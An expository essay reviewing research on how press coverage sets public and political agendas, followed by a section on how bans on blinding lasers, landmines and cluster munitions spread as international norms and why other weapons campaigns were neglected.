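Campaigners against fallout, the arms race and CFCs all courted reporters, expecting coverage to alarm the public and public alarm to move governments. When the earliest of them began, there was little evidence in social science for this expectation. American researchers had begun studying propaganda around 1940, when fascism and the spread of radio made it look dangerous. They found that political messages strengthened existing preferences and seldom reversed them, though many had expected the public to be easy to lead. Researchers came to call this "minimal effects".

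In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press may often fail to tell people what to think, but that it is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Cohen had talked to reporters and officials but had not measured what was on readers' minds. Over the next half-century other researchers did, and some also studied the harder question of whether governments took up the issues the press covered.

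### Undecided voters in Chapel Hill

McCombs and Shaw, two journalism professors at the University of North Carolina, tested Cohen's idea on local voters during the 1968 presidential campaign. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reports interviews with 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill between 18 September and 6 October. All were undecided, since such voters seemed most open to campaign news. Each named the main problems the government should address, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over almost the same weeks, the researchers collected the news that people in Chapel Hill read and watched, from four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the NBC and CBS evening news. They sorted the stories and the voters' answers into the same categories, such as foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights, and compared how much the news and the voters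 emphasised each one.

The voters' concerns correlated almost perfectly with both the prominent stories (0.967) and the minor ones (0.979). A correlation runs from −1, when two lists are exact opposites, to +1, when they agree completely. The simplest kind uses only the order of the issues, as the example of an invented town shows.

| Issue | Rank in the press | Rank among voters | Difference (d) | d² |
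|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Taxes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Schools | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospitals | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Roads | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n issues, the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. If the voters had put roads first and crime last, and agreed with the press on everything else, the result would have been −0.6. A high figure is easier to get from a short list than it looks. Five issues can stand in 120 different orders, and 8 of them score 0.8 or better, so pure luck would produce such a match about one time in fifteen.

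The formula treats the two columns alike, so the result does not show which came first. Editors may have led the voters, or they may have printed what readers already cared about, or a crime wave may have worried both. McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove that the press sets the agenda, but they thought the other explanations less likely. They argued that few voters ever see a presidential candidate in person, so nearly everything voters know about a campaign comes through the news. This argument is good for foreign policy but weaker for crime or taxes, which people experience directly. They also doubted that editors were simply matching their readers' tastes, because other studies had found that editors and readers had quite different tastes, and none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill.

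The researchers said less about the candidates, although they noted that coverage reflected to a considerable degree what the candidates stressed, so the campaigns may have set the agenda for both the press and the voters. They also compared groups rather than individuals. If some voters care only about the war and others only about crime, the group's ranking can match the front page even though no single voter's ranking does.

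McCombs and Shaw also tested whether the concerns of the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate more closely matched news about that candidate or the news as a whole. If people took in only what suited them, their concerns should have matched their candidate's news better. In 18 of 24 comparisons they matched the news as a whole better, which supported McCombs and Shaw's argument. These voters had absorbed a shared list of problems even though the three candidates stressed very different ones.

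### Doctoring the evening news

To test which way the influence runs, researchers had to change the news and see whether the audience's views changed too. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, did this with residents of New Haven, Connecticut, who had answered an advertisement offering $20 to take part in research on television. On the first day, the participants rated the importance of several national problems. On each of the next four days, they went to an office at Yale University and watched what they thought was a recording of the previous evening's network news. The researchers had added older stories from an archive and cut others to make room. A day after the last broadcast, the participants rated the problems again.

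In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories over the week about weaknesses in America's defences, and 15 people saw none. Those who saw the stories moved defence from sixth to second in their ranking of eight problems, while the other group ranked it about the same as before. A second experiment, in February 1981, split 44 people into three groups and showed each group stories about a different problem. Defence rose from sixth to fourth in the group that saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second in the group that saw stories about pollution. Stories about inflation made no difference, but participants had already rated it an average of 18.5 out of 20, so it had almost no room to rise.

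The researchers also found an effect they called priming, in which people judge a leader by the problems in the news. Among viewers who saw the defence stories in the second experiment, ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defence correlated at 0.88 with ratings of his presidency overall, compared with 0.53 among the other viewers. A politician therefore has a reason to care about coverage even if it changes nobody's opinion on the issue.

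Viewers who mentally argued with the stories were less influenced by them, and they tended to know more about politics. This would help explain why a warning can alarm many ordinary viewers but not specialists in the subject. How much of a story viewers remembered did not affect its influence on them.

The 72 paid volunteers, all from one city, were a small and unusual audience, and Iyengar and his colleagues could not say how long the effects lasted beyond a day. But because they had chosen the stories themselves and assigned the volunteers to groups at random, the result could not be due to editors choosing stories to match their viewers' concerns.

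Later researchers repeated the Chapel Hill comparison in many places, with weaker results. In 2019 Yunjuan Luo and three colleagues pooled 67 studies published between 1972 and 2015 and found an average correlation of 0.49, about half the original figure. That is still a substantial link for social science, but like the original, most of these studies could not show whether coverage shaped public concern or followed it. A comparison of 16 nations found that the strength of the link varied with economic development and press freedom, as well as with people's age, education and politics (University of Kansas, *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country*, 2018). *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field had moved from studying which issues coverage makes prominent to studying which features of an issue it stresses, which brought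 it close to the study of framing.

### How attention fades

In 1972, the year McCombs and Shaw published their survey, the economist Anthony Downs wrote an essay about how public attention changes over years. *Up and Down with Ecology* described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages.

1. Before the public notices, the problem already exists and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are worried.
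2. Then comes alarmed discovery, often after some dramatic event. People are shocked, and also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly if it tries.
3. People start to realise the cost. A real solution would take a great deal of money and would require large groups to give something up. Many find that they benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines gradually. Some people lose heart, others feel threatened by the remedies or get bored, and a newer problem is reaching its own stage of discovery.
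5. After that the issue lives on with less attention and occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually survive, and the issue tends to get more attention than it did before anyone discovered it.

Downs expected only some issues to go through this cycle, namely those where most people do not suffer from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting enough to keep an audience. He thought pollution would hold attention longer than most issues because it threatened nearly everyone, and people could see it, smell it and blame it on a small number of companies.

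The nuclear freeze followed the stages of Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle fairly closely, from the referendums of 1982 to the drop in coverage after 1983. The ozone warning did not, because governments had a remedy whose cost most people never noticed. Predictions about a technology's future dangers fit his conditions for the cycle well, because hardly anyone is suffering yet and many people may already be earning money from the technology.

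Downs offered examples rather than data, and his stages have no fixed length, so almost any rise and fall in attention could fit them. His last stage is the most useful for judging warnings, because a warning that leads to an institution while people are still alarmed can have effects after the alarm fades. The United States held its first Earth Day in April 1970, and by the end of that year President Nixon had created the Environmental Protection Agency and signed a strong Clean Air Act. Public enthusiasm cooled within a few years, but the agency went on writing and enforcing rules.

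### Kingdon's interviews

Between 1976 and 1979, John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, carried out 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, among them congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and researchers. He asked them which problems they were working on and why those had come up. In his book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that the press played a small part in setting the policy agenda. People described the press as important in only about a quarter of the interviews, compared with more than four fifths for interest groups and two thirds for academics, researchers and consultants.

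Kingdon concluded that "the media report what is going on in government, by and large". He found a few cases in which coverage had started something, but thought them rare. Reporters moved from story to story too quickly to have much effect on a process that takes years, and they preferred dramatic moments, which usually come near the end. By the time a floor vote made the news, specialists had settled most of the bill's content.

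His explanation of why an issue does get onto the government's agenda has had more influence than his remarks about the press. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution review of this research, summarises it as three streams that run through government at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should deal with, perhaps because of a disaster or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals and discard those that are unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens briefly when the three streams come together. Some windows are predictable, such as those opened by a budget or an expiring law, and others follow a crisis or a change of government.

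The people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend years waiting for such a moment with a proposal ready. One of his examples was Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minneapolis who wanted patients to pay a fixed sum in advance for all their care. In 1970 the Nixon administration was looking for a cheap answer to rising medical costs. Ellwood met its officials and gave his idea a new name, the health maintenance organisation, and the administration soon adopted it. Congress passed a law to support such organisations in 1973. The officials already thought costs were a problem, and Ellwood gave them a proposal they could use.

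Kingdon thought that academics generally had more effect on the choice of proposals than on which problems governments took up. If so, scientists would find it harder to get a problem taken up than to influence the response. Franck's group had a proposal in 1945 but no opportunity to get it adopted, because the officials they addressed did not see the use of the bomb as a problem. The chemists who warned about ozone waited 13 years for their opportunity.

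His interviews are limited as evidence about the press because officials may not notice how far news coverage determines which of their many worries feels urgent, and few would want to admit it. Wolfe and colleagues argue that he overlooked the power of coverage to focus whole institutions on one set of issues rather than another. They also point to research finding that when a government moves in one direction, the public's wish for more of the same tends to fall. A study that looks only for influence from press to public to government will miss this feedback from policy to the public.

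### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues over decades in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that most policies hardly change for long periods and then change a great deal in a short time, a pattern they called "punctuated equilibrium", after a term in evolutionary biology. During the stable periods, a small group of agencies, legislators and companies controls an issue and the accepted way of thinking about it. Baumgartner and Jones called this a policy monopoly. It breaks down when critics bring the issue to people who had paid it no attention, often by finding another court, committee or level of government that will listen, and the new attention attracts more.

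Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which had denied the harm from fallout, promoted reactors together with a friendly congressional committee, the manufacturers and the electricity companies. Coverage was largely favourable. From the late 1960s scientists, some of them employed by the commission, publicly questioned the safety of reactors. Coverage turned critical, and opponents took their case to the courts, the states and other committees in Congress. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and soon abolished the committee. American companies had almost stopped ordering reactors by March 1979, when one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, so the accident confirmed a reversal that had largely happened already. The critics had also been helped by the rising costs of reactors, which had become much more expensive,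 and by demand for electricity, which was growing more slowly than companies had planned for.

Baumgartner and Jones gave the press more importance than Kingdon did. "Media attention sometimes precedes and sometimes follows changes in attention by government agencies", they wrote, and each can reinforce the other. Wolfe and colleagues describe such a loop around crime in the 1980s. Rising crime brought more coverage and public worry, which led to more government activity, which was itself news. This continued after the crime rate had stopped rising. Part of the disagreement with Kingdon probably comes from the length of time each study covered. Interviews about four years in Washington are good for finding out who wrote a bill, but no single official would have seen the tone of coverage change over fifteen years.

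Most policy monopolies survive most criticism, so the theory is better at explaining sudden change than at predicting it. Thomas Birkland compared what Congress did after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found, in Signé's summary, that these focusing events do not open policy windows by themselves, even though everyone learns of the problem on the same day. Much depends on whether the causes and the harm are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

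In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Environmental groups had an obvious culprit and pictures of dying seabirds, and Congress, which had been arguing over an oil-spill liability bill for more than a decade, passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Hurricanes did more damage, but few organised groups lobbied for better preparation between storms, and the hearings afterwards dealt mostly with relief for victims. After earthquakes, geologists and engineers already had long-standing proposals for research and safer buildings. Scientists can use a disaster to advance their proposals if they are organised before it happens. Those who warn of something that has never happened have no such event to point to, which is partly why Hansen's testimony during the heat wave of 1988 drew more attention than the more careful report of 1979.

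### Words and deeds

By the early 2000s researchers had compared press coverage with the agendas of presidents, parliaments and parties, and their results conflicted. In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006) compared 19 such studies. Almost half found that the press strongly influenced politicians, four found a considerable influence, three a weak one and four hardly any. Walgrave and Van Aelst traced the disagreement largely to four choices researchers had made about what to measure.

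The influence of the press depends partly on the type of issue, and is greater for problems that people cannot observe for themselves. In a Canadian study of three issues, politicians followed the coverage most clearly on the environment. The press also seems to have more influence on new issues, because politicians have not yet taken a position. Coverage seems to have more effect when it defines a problem clearly and points to a solution. Reports full of "ifs" and "mights" have less effect, which is difficult for honest scientists, whose warnings usually contain both.

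The press's influence also depended on the outlet. In one American study, *The New York Times* influenced Congress only indirectly, through the television network ABC. Walgrave and Van Aelst cite a German researcher's view that strong effects require most outlets to keep covering the same issue in a similar way, which seldom happens outside a crisis.

Studies of election campaigns found less press influence on politics than studies of ordinary times. Parties flood reporters with events and statements during campaigns, and in one Australian study they generated almost 85% of the campaign stories. In the 1990 race for governor of Texas, the candidates' advertisements shaped the television news, but the news did not shape the candidates' agendas. An election may therefore be a bad time for an outsider with a warning to change what politicians talk about, even though voters are paying attention.

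The remaining choice, what to count as a politician's response, explains the most about why findings differed. A response can be symbolic, such as a speech, a press release or a question in parliament, or substantive, such as a law, a budget or a regulation. Every researcher who had found strong influence had measured symbolic responses, while those who looked at laws and spending found much weaker influence. A study of crime in the United States from 1950 to 1980 found that coverage could affect what officials said about crime but not how they used their resources.

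Walgrave and Van Aelst explain the gap by the resources and time that political action takes. People can easily shift their attention, but a government has to move staff, money and time away from something else, usually against resistance. Politicians also gain most by responding while the story is still in the news, and few can do more than speak within a day or two. Speaking may be enough, since a statement of concern often reassures the public as well as a policy would. They expected members of parliament to respond quickly and symbolically, governments to respond slowly and with more substance, and only strong presidents to respond both quickly and with substance. The senators who called for action within days of Coxon's resignation fit this expectation for legislators.

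Politicians have reasons to respond to coverage even when it tells them nothing new. In a later review, *Media, political agendas and public policy*, van Aelst points out that they use the news to judge what voters care about and to learn what rival politicians are planning. They also believe that coverage has a large effect on other people, and act on that belief whether or not it is correct. In a study of the Israeli parliament, members who thought the press had more influence on the public tried harder to appear in it, and their work in parliament changed as well. The power of the press over politicians therefore depends partly on how much influence they expect it to have, so press coverage of a warning can affect them before it changes voters' minds.

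### How often nothing happens

Studies of famous reforms cannot show how often attempts at reform fail. To address this, Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues studied a random sample of 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying the US federal government. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they interviewed more than 300 people on all sides and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten of the issues.

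The side with more money did not win much more often. The researchers thought this was partly because rich and poor organisations often ended up on the same side, and partly because existing policy already reflected advantages the wealthy had won earlier. Defenders of the status quo also had an easier task, because a new law in the United States has to survive committees, two chambers and a possible veto, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these points. They can often do this by raising doubts about cost or unintended effects. When policy did change, the change was usually large, as punctuated equilibrium would suggest.

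The lobbyists also found it very hard to reframe an issue. They worked constantly on their arguments, but the general understanding shifted on only a handful of the 98 issues within the four years, because opponents and officials who knew the subject answered every new argument. Campaigns for new rules face these odds even before anyone has decided whether the danger is real. But most of the issues were obscure and got little coverage, so the figures are a better guide to ordinary lobbying than to lobbying over a danger that gets heavy coverage.

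### An experiment on the national conversation

Researchers still lacked an experiment outside the laboratory until Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published one in *Science* in 2017, after spending years arranging it. They persuaded 48 American news outlets, most of them small, to take part. For each trial, a few outlets agreed to write about a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks, chose one at random for the articles to appear in, and used the other for comparison. Then they counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, including posts by people who had probably never seen the articles.

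The articles produced 13,166 additional posts over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's posts, or an increase of about 9% over the seven days. The effect was similar for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and across regions. This is a large effect for a few small outlets, and it settles a question McCombs and Shaw had to leave open, which was whether the press influences the public's concerns or follows them.

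In Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation*, King said that "one journalist can really shape the national conversation". The experiment supports a narrower claim. It took several outlets publishing together, the effect was measured over days, and people who post about politics on Twitter are a small and talkative part of the public. The researchers did not test whether anyone ranked the issue higher among the country's problems, or track whether Congress took up the topics.

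### Why attention is easier to move than law

Evidence that the press can shift attention now comes from surveys, laboratory experiments and a randomised trial with real outlets, but evidence that it can change the law is thinner and less consistent. *Agenda-setting studies in public policy* (Baumgartner, Bevan and Sebők, 2026) reviewed the research that grew out of the Chapel Hill study and found that much of the innovation was in method. Computers can now sort huge collections of news stories, hearings and speeches by topic, which student assistants once did by hand, so researchers can follow several agendas at once far more easily. *Unveiling Climate Adaptation* (Roth, Bai and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used records from 2012 to 2021 to study how science, the press, politics and policy on climate adaptation were connected in Britain and the Netherlands. But classifying what politicians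 talk about is much easier than judging whether a law is strict, so the new tools are better suited to studying symbolic politics than changes in law.

Even on attention, the direction of influence can change with the issue. *Mutual Influences in Economic Agendas* (2024), which covers the United States from 1978 to 2018, reports that the press and the public both raised the prominence of economic worries among politicians, but politicians had no such influence on the press or the public. Kingdon's officials, who worked on health and transport, had described nearly the opposite. Voters feel the economy directly, and politicians know voters will hold them responsible for it. Signé also describes a study by Daniel Schiff that found public discussion of AI on social media drew Congress's attention when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics.

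Later scholars have extended Kingdon's model to explain why so many issues reach the agenda and stop there. Signé describes a version by Nicole Herweg and her colleagues with two windows. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together and somebody drafts a bill. In the decision window, its supporters have to assemble a majority and get past everyone with the power to block it. Press coverage helps greatly in the agenda window. In the decision window, the outcome depends on who holds the votes, what they want in exchange and how much time is left, and coverage doesn't settle any of these.

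Press coverage may even slow legislation. Wolfe's work on Congress also indicates that the most heavily covered bills took longer to pass. A likely reason is that publicity reaches opponents too, including some who had not realised that the bill would hurt them.

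## 1992 to 2014: how weapons bans became norms, and why other causes were passed over

Most research on agendas studied a single country, where a legislature can pass a law and courts can enforce it. States have no legislature above them, so people who warn about a weapon have to persuade governments one at a time, including some that own it. Between 1995 and 2008, many governments agreed to ban blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. In the same years, campaigns against other weapons failed, though some of those weapons looked just as cruel. Political scientists first tried to explain such differences by the influence of experts, and later by the work of campaigners.

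### What experts can offer a government

Governments sometimes need experts to explain a problem before they can work out their own interests. A minister who hears that the ozone layer is thinning, for example, needs to know what CFCs do and who would gain or lose from a ban. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert influence, called the networks that supply such explanations "epistemic communities". Their members have recognised expertise and share values, policy goals, and views about what causes a problem and how to judge the evidence.

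Economists as a profession are not an epistemic community, because they share methods but not goals, though a school of development economists pressing for one approach might be. Lobbyists and campaigners share goals, but Haas thought that only an epistemic community would withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermined its account of the causes. In international talks on whaling, the zoologists who studied whales formed such a community, while the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not.

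Haas expected experts to gain influence when a crisis or a scientific surprise upsets official routine. Officials then ask for advice, and the experts rule out some options and may change what officials think their country needs. If the experts also take posts in ministries and international organisations, their influence outlasts the crisis. For example, ecologists working on pollution in the Mediterranean persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

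Haas did not think that experts usually prevail. When they disagree, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds, and the distribution of power among states limits what even a united group can achieve. He studied experts' influence rather than their accuracy, so an epistemic community in his sense can persuade governments and still be wrong. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists, although Haas had meant the idea to cover other professions too.

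Experts have difficulty influencing weapons policy because generals are seldom uncertain about what a weapon is for. In 1997 doctors working with the International Committee of the Red Cross used records of the war-wounded to propose medical criteria for deciding when a weapon causes excessive injury. The doctors had good data, but several governments objected because they did not want medical criteria to determine which weapons they could own. The committee withdrew the proposal in 2001.

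### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the most widely used account of how new norms spread. It draws mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war, and divides the process into three stages in which different people act for different reasons.

| Stage | Who acts | Main motives | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
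| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through an organisation | Empathy, altruism, belief in the cause | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, reputation, esteem | Praise, criticism and pressure to conform |
| Internalisation | Lawyers, professions, civil servants | Conformity | Habit and training |

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to persuade others to accept a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured doctors as spoils of war. Campaigners for women's votes met even more resistance and sometimes broke the rules on purpose to draw attention to their exclusion.

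In a norm cascade, states adopt a norm quickly because others have done so. Leaders want their country to belong to a respected group, and they worry that criticism from abroad will weaken them at home. For example, 20 countries had given women the vote by 1930, some 80 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 in the United States, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Before 1930, countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from their own suffrage movements, but afterwards some did so without such pressure.

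Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it needs the support of some critical states. A state that neither makes nor uses a weapon is not usually critical to a ban on it, but a state may be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Finnemore and Sikkink called both ideas tentative and admitted that nobody had a theory of why a cascade begins when it does.

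An internalised norm is one that people no longer discuss. Few governments, for example, debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Such norms are powerful but easy to overlook because nobody has to defend them.

### Why harm to the body persuades

In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that campaigns were best at winning support across very different cultures when they concerned legal equality of opportunity or bodily harm to people seen as vulnerable or innocent, especially if few steps separated the harm from whoever was responsible. People can readily blame whoever laid a mine for a child's lost leg, but it is hard to agree on whom to blame when a child goes hungry because a government changed its tariffs, since so many steps lie between the two.

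This helps explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes succeeded, while the campaign against alcohol, which many of the same people organised, never reached a tipping point. Opinion hardened against smoking once people learned that it harmed bystanders as well as smokers.

Campaigners can also shorten the causal chain by how they describe it. In the 1970s critics of the food company Nestlé blamed infant deaths in poor countries on its marketing, which led mothers to give up breastfeeding and mix milk powder with dirty water. They could have blamed the water itself, or poverty. In 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against. The code was a recommendation, so the campaign changed what governments expected of companies without creating a treaty obligation.

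Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the ban on chemical weapons, did not think the nature of the harm could explain so much. He argued that these weapons are no more terrible than many that remain legal, and that the ban benefited from an existing association between chemical weapons and poison, which earlier rules prohibited. If he is right, a campaign's success depends partly on whether it can link the weapon to something governments have already condemned.

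### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger of lasers built to blind soldiers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The Red Cross committee then held meetings of eye specialists, laser scientists and military lawyers between 1989 and 1991, and published the results. By 1995, a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the US Army was developing one of its own. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, published its findings on the American programmes.

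In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that states can extend with protocols on particular weapons, adopted a protocol prohibiting the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The members decide by consensus, so any major military power could have blocked the protocol, but none did. More than a hundred states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is known to have fielded such weapons widely since.

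The laser protocol is the best precedent for a warning about a weapon that has not yet done much harm. Campaigners could not point to large numbers of victims, but blindness is easy to imagine, and officers could picture their own troops suffering it. The ban also required armies to give up little, because it does not cover lasers that only dazzle, or blindness that occurs as a side effect of range-finders and target markers. Armies kept the lasers they valued most. Because few generals wanted the banned weapons, the protocol is weak evidence that a warning could stop a weapon they considered essential.

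### Landmines and the one-third rule

By 1992 armies had used antipersonnel mines by the million for half a century. A mine can be set off by a farmer as easily as by a soldier, and it can explode decades after a war ends. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians, in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. In October 1992 six organisations, among them Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with the American activist Jody Williams as coordinator.

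The campaign first sought a ban through the 1980 convention. In May 1996 the convention's members tightened the existing rules on mines but did not ban them, because states that relied on mines could block a ban by withholding consent. That October Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments sympathetic to a ban. At the end Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet drafted. The negotiators wrote it outside the convention, under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if consensus failed.

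The next table combines Finnemore and Sikkink's counts of supporting states for May and December 1997 with figures from the conferences. The shares are out of the 185 members the United Nations had at the time.

| Date | States | Share | What they had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | about 40 | 22% | Called for a ban |
| October 1996 | 50 | 27% | Supported the Ottawa declaration |
| May 1997 | 60 | 32% | Supported a ban |
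| June 1997 | 97 | 52% | Signed a declaration in Brussels |
| December 1997 | 124 | 67% | Signed the treaty |

The campaign took more than four years to win over a third of the world's states, but only seven more months to double that number. The new supporters included critical states such as Britain and France, which both produced mines and backed the treaty in mid-1997, and South Africa, which had announced its own ban in February. The campaign also received heavy press coverage, especially when Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997. She died the day before the final negotiations opened in Oslo. At those negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and left when the other states refused.

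The figures fit the one-third rule closely, but they may be weak evidence for it. They mix statements of support with signatures, which are a firmer commitment, and Axworthy's deadline would have produced a rush of signatures in December regardless of what happened in May. Signing was also easy for governments that had few mines or no plans to use them. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested in a footnote that the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force may indicate the critical mass. The landmine treaty needed only 40, well under a third of all states, and entered into force in March 1999. The evidence is stronger for their claim that support grew much faster after mid-1997 than before.

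The treaty bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, and requires them to clear mined land and help victims. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, although better reporting in later years makes the comparison rough. Of the warnings in this period, the one about mines got furthest, going from press coverage to a binding rule that most treaty members obeyed.

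### Napalm first, cluster munitions 30 years later

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives, called bomblets, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and then act like landmines. American aircraft dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos during the Vietnam War, and people there still die from them. Napalm, a burning jelly, became notorious in the same war. Both weapons harmed civilians terribly, but governments restricted napalm in 1980, and many of them banned cluster munitions only in 2008.

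Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, attributed the difference to salience. She traced the attention each weapon received from the press, campaigners and diplomats in the decades before the 1980 convention, and found that napalm received far more than cluster munitions. Protesters picketed Dow Chemical, which made napalm, and in 1972 newspapers around the world printed the photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl running from a napalm attack. Most people had never heard of cluster munitions, which came in many types under many names. Sweden and several other states proposed banning them in 1974, but few governments showed interest. Evidence of harm and a solution were available, but Rosert thought the issue lacked attention.

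Her comparison suggests that attention is necessary for a new norm, but the case of napalm shows that attention may achieve little. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons forbids using them against civilians or dropping them from the air on military targets in populated areas. Armies may still own napalm and use it against troops elsewhere.

Cluster munitions attracted attention after the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, when organisations that had campaigned against mines noticed that unexploded bomblets did the same damage. The UN estimated that Israel fired up to four million bomblets in the last days of its 2006 war in Lebanon, and perhaps a million failed to explode. That November the members of the 1980 convention could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then followed Canada's example and invited willing states to Oslo, where 46 promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty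 by the end of 2008. Ninety-four states signed it that December.

This cascade was weaker. Ninety-four states signed, about half the world's total, and membership has since grown only to about 110. The treaty exempts some newer munitions that contain fewer than ten bomblets, and it allows members to fight alongside allies who use banned munitions. The United States, Russia, Ukraine and Israel never joined. When the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, Britain, Canada and Spain restated their opposition, but the deliveries continued. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave.

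### The organisations that choose

Campaigns that nobody joined leave few records and attract less attention from historians than successful ones. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied these neglected causes in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011). She pointed out that international campaigners had ignored at least as many weapons as they had got banned. She compared two successes, the bans on landmines and blinding lasers, with two weapons that had no serious campaign against them at the time: depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

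Carpenter traced the difference to gatekeepers, influential organisations whose decision to take up an issue determines whether others will. In weapons campaigning the main ones were Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Small groups look to them before joining a cause, and diplomats and reporters treat their interest as a sign that the cause is serious. *Humanitarian security regimes* (Garcia, 2015) describes the central role of Human Rights Watch, which convened 90 representatives of non-governmental organisations in New York in October 2012 to plan the future of disarmament campaigning.

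For her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter surveyed people who worked on human security, meaning the protection of individuals rather than states, and mapped the links between their organisations' websites to see which were best connected. She and her colleagues also asked practitioners in focus groups why some issues win support and others do not. She then followed three causes whose supporters had struggled to get attention: compensation from armies for civilians harmed in lawful attacks, a ban on autonomous weapons, and opposition to the circumcision of baby boys.

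*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), which reports on the focus groups, sorts the practitioners' answers into five sets of factors: the people promoting an issue, the organisation deciding whether to adopt it, the wider political situation, the nature of the issue, and relations between organisations in the network. When the practitioners judged particular proposals, they most consistently cited the nature of the issue and relations in the network. An organisation may hesitate because a partner already works on the subject, because a new campaign would compete with an existing one, or because the people proposing it have the wrong connections.

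Carpenter's argument helps explain cases that bodily harm cannot. Opponents of circumcising baby boys could point to physical harm, innocent victims and a very short causal chain, but the large human rights organisations did not take up the cause. The practice has religious meaning for Jews and Muslims, and trials in Africa had found that circumcising adult men lowered their risk of HIV. Campaigners against the cutting of girls had faced a similar problem. They made little progress until they stopped calling it "female circumcision", which invited comparison with the male kind, and began calling it "female genital mutilation".

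The strongest evidence for the gatekeepers' power came from the case of autonomous weapons, which Carpenter had studied as a neglected issue. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, campaigners had warned about these weapons since 2004 with almost no response, but within a month of a Human Rights Watch report in 2012, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. The campaign had no victims to point to, which fits poorly with Keck and Sikkink's theory. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, discuss it alongside the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

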